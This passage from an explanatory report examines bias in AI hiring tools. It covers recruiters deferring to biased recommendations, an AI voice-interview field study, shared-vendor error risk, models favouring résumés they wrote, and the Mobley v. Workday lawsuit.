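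Updates are riskier with general language models, because the employer doesn't control the updates. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favored white-sounding names, while its successor, GPT-4o-mini, favored Black-sounding ones. An employer that had written instructions to offset the first bias could have made the second one worse by keeping those instructions after upgrading. An activation edit doesn't carry over to a new model, since its directions come from the internal numbers of the old one.

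The employer may not notice that anything has changed, because a platform can gain new features long after the employer has set it up. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, gives the example of Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Workday bought another screening company, HiredScore, in 2024.

Some tools may also relearn a bias from their users. According to a court order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a lawsuit over Workday's software, the plaintiffs allege that one tool can detect that an employer disfavors members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. The allegation is unproven, but any tool that keeps training on recruiters' choices could behave this way, gradually undoing a correction made before the tool was sold.

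### Recruiters who see the recommendations

Recruiters can undo a correction without changing the software. If a tool passes half of the men and half of the women, its impact ratio is 1. If a recruiter then interviews 60% of the men and 45% of the women who passed, 30% of all male applicants and 22.5% of all female applicants get an interview. The impact ratio for the whole process is 0.75.

Guidance on hiring software usually treats human review as a safeguard, assuming that a person will catch the tool's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research panel and had usable data from 528, covering 1,526 rounds of résumé screening.

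In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and another two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers threw out any round in which a participant chose him. All the candidates were men, and their names and membership in student or heritage groups indicated their race.

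The first round had no AI recommendations, and the other three had simulated ones with different amounts of bias. To set the moderate level of bias, the researchers ran résumés through three real language models of the kind that match résumés to jobs, and copied how often these favored white candidates. They also reversed that bias, and tested extreme versions in which the AI recommended every candidate of one race and none of the other.

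Because participants had to pick three of the four suitable candidates, every shortlist had either a white or a non-white majority. The table gives the results for eight well-paid occupations, including nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| Recommendations shown | Recommendations favoring white candidates | Shortlists with a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
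| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the extreme bias only slightly. Results for eight low-paid occupations were similar. The 90% figure works out to a selection rate of about 95% for white candidates and 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. The moderate bias gives a ratio of about 0.71, which is also below four fifths. The 90% figure doesn't mean that nine in ten of the people chosen were white, since every shortlist included at least one non-white candidate.

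Rating the AI's recommendations as poor did little to protect participants from their influence. Those who did so were still 44.6% less likely to favor white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones. Hiring experience didn't noticeably reduce the influence either. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

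The experiment made it easy to follow the AI. The four suitable candidates were about equally good, so participants could accept its recommendations without choosing worse candidates, and nobody had to work with the people chosen. A recruiter might object if the AI passed over a clearly better candidate. But the real recruiters in Cowgill's experiment also deferred readily to a model.

This deference is partly good news for a corrected tool. Participants who saw balanced recommendations chose balanced shortlists, so they did not undo the tool's fairness. But participants also chose balanced shortlists without any AI, so the experiment can't show whether a fair tool would restrain a prejudiced recruiter. It does give strong reason to doubt that a human reviewer will compensate for a failed correction.

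Applicants may feel better about a process that includes a person, whether or not that person changes anything. A review of recruitment systems, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), cites two studies in which applicants thought more highly of an organization when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection.

### AI and human screening in the field

Laboratory studies can't show how AI changes who gets real jobs. The largest field experiment on AI interviews had encouraging results for the tools but provides less evidence about bias. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. The company received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial check to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview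 with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, and the AI told applicants that it was an AI. Human recruiters made all the decisions, based on the interview and a standardized test of language and analytical skills. The recruiters had predicted that the AI would produce worse interviews, fewer offers and lower retention.

They were wrong about all three. Of the applicants interviewed by AI, 9.73% received offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people. The AI-interviewed applicants were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The AI interviews covered more of the required topics and drew out more of the information that recruiters relied on. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, although they found the AI less natural. The AI had technical trouble in 7% of interviews,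 and 5% of applicants hung up because they didn't want to talk to it.

Of the applicants surveyed, 5.98% reported gender discrimination after a human interview and 3.30% after an AI interview. Fewer people feeling discriminated against is a benefit, particularly if fear of bias deters some from applying. But these figures measure applicants' perceptions and don't show that the AI closed a gap in job offers between men and women, or that there was one. Poets&Quants for Execs, in *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, reports no evidence of discrimination by the human recruiters.

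Jabarian and Henkel's experiment therefore supports using AI to collect information. It provides little evidence on using AI to score or reject people, because recruiters still did that themselves. The partner company had no role in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as its chief AI economist after the study ended.

Letting applicants avoid the AI also has drawbacks. In the group that had a choice, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up in which offering a choice helped firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantaged less experienced ones. One possible reason is that choosing the AI becomes a sign of weakness once weaker applicants tend to choose it. A right to opt out could then hurt some of the people it is meant to protect.

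Two other experiments provide evidence that AI assesses people more fairly than recruiters do. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, the experiment with recorded interviews, found several cognitive biases in the recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI's. Cowgill's résumé model increased the hiring of women and racial minorities, although its developers hadn't corrected it. Cowgill's evidence is more direct because it concerns who was hired. Neither experiment followed a corrected tool for years at different employers, which would be needed to support the fourth premise.

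### When many employers share a vendor

A tool's mistakes hurt an applicant more when many employers use the same tool. Suppose an applicant is well qualified for five jobs, and each employer wrongly rejects one in five good applicants. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five use the same model with the same settings, so that a mistake about her at one employer is repeated at the others, the chance is one in five. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would not reveal the difference.

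Real cases fall in between, as Bommasani and colleagues found for pymetrics, which built a separate model for each client. Different cut-offs also help, since an applicant who falls just short at one employer may pass at another.

Workday is a large shared vendor, but its size is a misleading measure of this risk because employers can collect applications through its platform without using a model to score them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 11,500 organizations use the company's software. Columbus' BIN 1230, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), cites testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through it in 2024. But the disputed AI features are optional. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched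 on at least one of them and nearly 500 that had not.

When many employers use the same hiring tool, a vendor that finds a fault causing bias can fix it for all of them at once, much faster than anyone could retrain recruiters at thousands of companies. A bad update spreads to all of them just as quickly.

### Résumés written by the model that grades them

Language models have created another kind of shared error. Many applicants now write their résumés with a chatbot, and an employer may screen them with the same underlying model. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), which started from 2,245 résumés written by people, found that models favor résumés they wrote themselves. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (October 2026) reports that AI evaluators favor certain models' writing regardless of the candidate's quality.

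An applicant's choice of chatbot isn't a protected trait, so a tool's preference for résumés written by its own model isn't illegal discrimination in itself. But it creates group bias if some groups use that model more than others. For example, a tool might pass 60% of the résumés its own model wrote and 30% of equally good ones that people wrote. If 80% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones use that model, the tool passes 42% of the older group and 54% of the younger group, a ratio of 0.78.

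An audit that swaps names or graduation dates would not detect whether a hiring tool favors résumés written with particular language models, because both versions of each résumé have the same writing style. The employer would have to rewrite résumés with several language models, keeping the facts the same, and compare the scores. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the tool's model, since a new one may score writing styles differently. Even if there were no gap between groups, the employer would be choosing some people because of the software they used to write their résumés, not because of their skills.

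### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, brought the lawsuit that has gone furthest on the question of who is responsible for a shared hiring tool. He filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021. The agency dismissed it in November 2022, and he sued Workday on February 21, 2023. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), he originally claimed to have applied for 80 to 100 positions since 2018 at companies that used Workday. Later accounts put the number at more than 100 since 2017.

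All of Mobley's applications failed. The trade publication HR Dive reports that many rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so Mobley inferred that software had made them. He alleges that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants because of race, age and disability. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which is historically Black, and the plaintiffs argue that the college's name could have served as a proxy for race. That is possible, but a proxy doesn't always hurt an applicant. The language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favored Morehouse graduates.

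Workday says the claims are false. In a statement published in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" and doesn't make hiring decisions, and that customers keep full control. But a tool that ignores race and age can still rely on proxies for them, which weakens the first point. The point about customer control raises a serious legal question, since Workday never had a job to offer Mobley.

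The plaintiffs answer that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco accepted this in July 2024 as a plausible basis for a claim, after dismissing an earlier version of the complaint. Strydom explains that Lin compared Workday's tools with a spreadsheet program. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40, the program's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools reject some candidates and recommend others, which employers traditionally did themselves. Lin rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, so the case went ahead on disparate impact.

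On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must join individually. It covers applicants aged 40 and over whose applications went through Workday's AI features. Applicants screened out only by criteria the employer chose don't qualify, because Workday is then just applying those criteria, as a spreadsheet could. Workday warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." The certification was preliminary and allowed the plaintiffs' lawyers to contact potential members. More than 15,000 have joined.

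Three more named plaintiffs later joined the suit, bringing claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately.

*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes her order of June 22, 2026, which mostly went against Workday. The company had argued that California's anti-discrimination law doesn't protect people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that it can apply, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs don't first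 have to show that each employer broke the law.

Lin also allowed one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, to argue that the software penalized signs of illness such as medical leave and employment gaps. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants and struck a theory that Workday was liable for how it hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. She did not decide whether either was true.

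The plaintiffs have had less success in getting evidence. In May 2026 the court refused their request for the applicant data of Workday's customers because they hadn't shown that Workday controlled it. In July the court found that the data is in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday can't freely enter under its contracts. Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The May ruling also let Workday keep its bias tests of this tool confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice.

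Workday may well test its tools as rigorously as it claims, but outsiders can't confirm this because the tests are secret, and employers can't count on seeing them either. Strydom advises employers to record which features they turned on and why, and to gather their own evidence that their screening is fair.

On September 14, 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked her to break up the age collective. It argues that two different companies built the three features in dispute, that each customer configures them separately, and that for most of the 15,000 people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they had obtained didn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

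Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on the features. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 356 million applications in 2024 led to about 27 million job offers, or one for every 13. Most applicants would report mostly rejections with or without AI. For the same reason, Mobley's long run of rejections doesn't show that software caused them. A useful comparison would need the selection rates of similar applicants at both kinds of employer, and those records are in the customers' accounts.

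No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She will decide who can sue together, not whether the software treated any of them unfairly.
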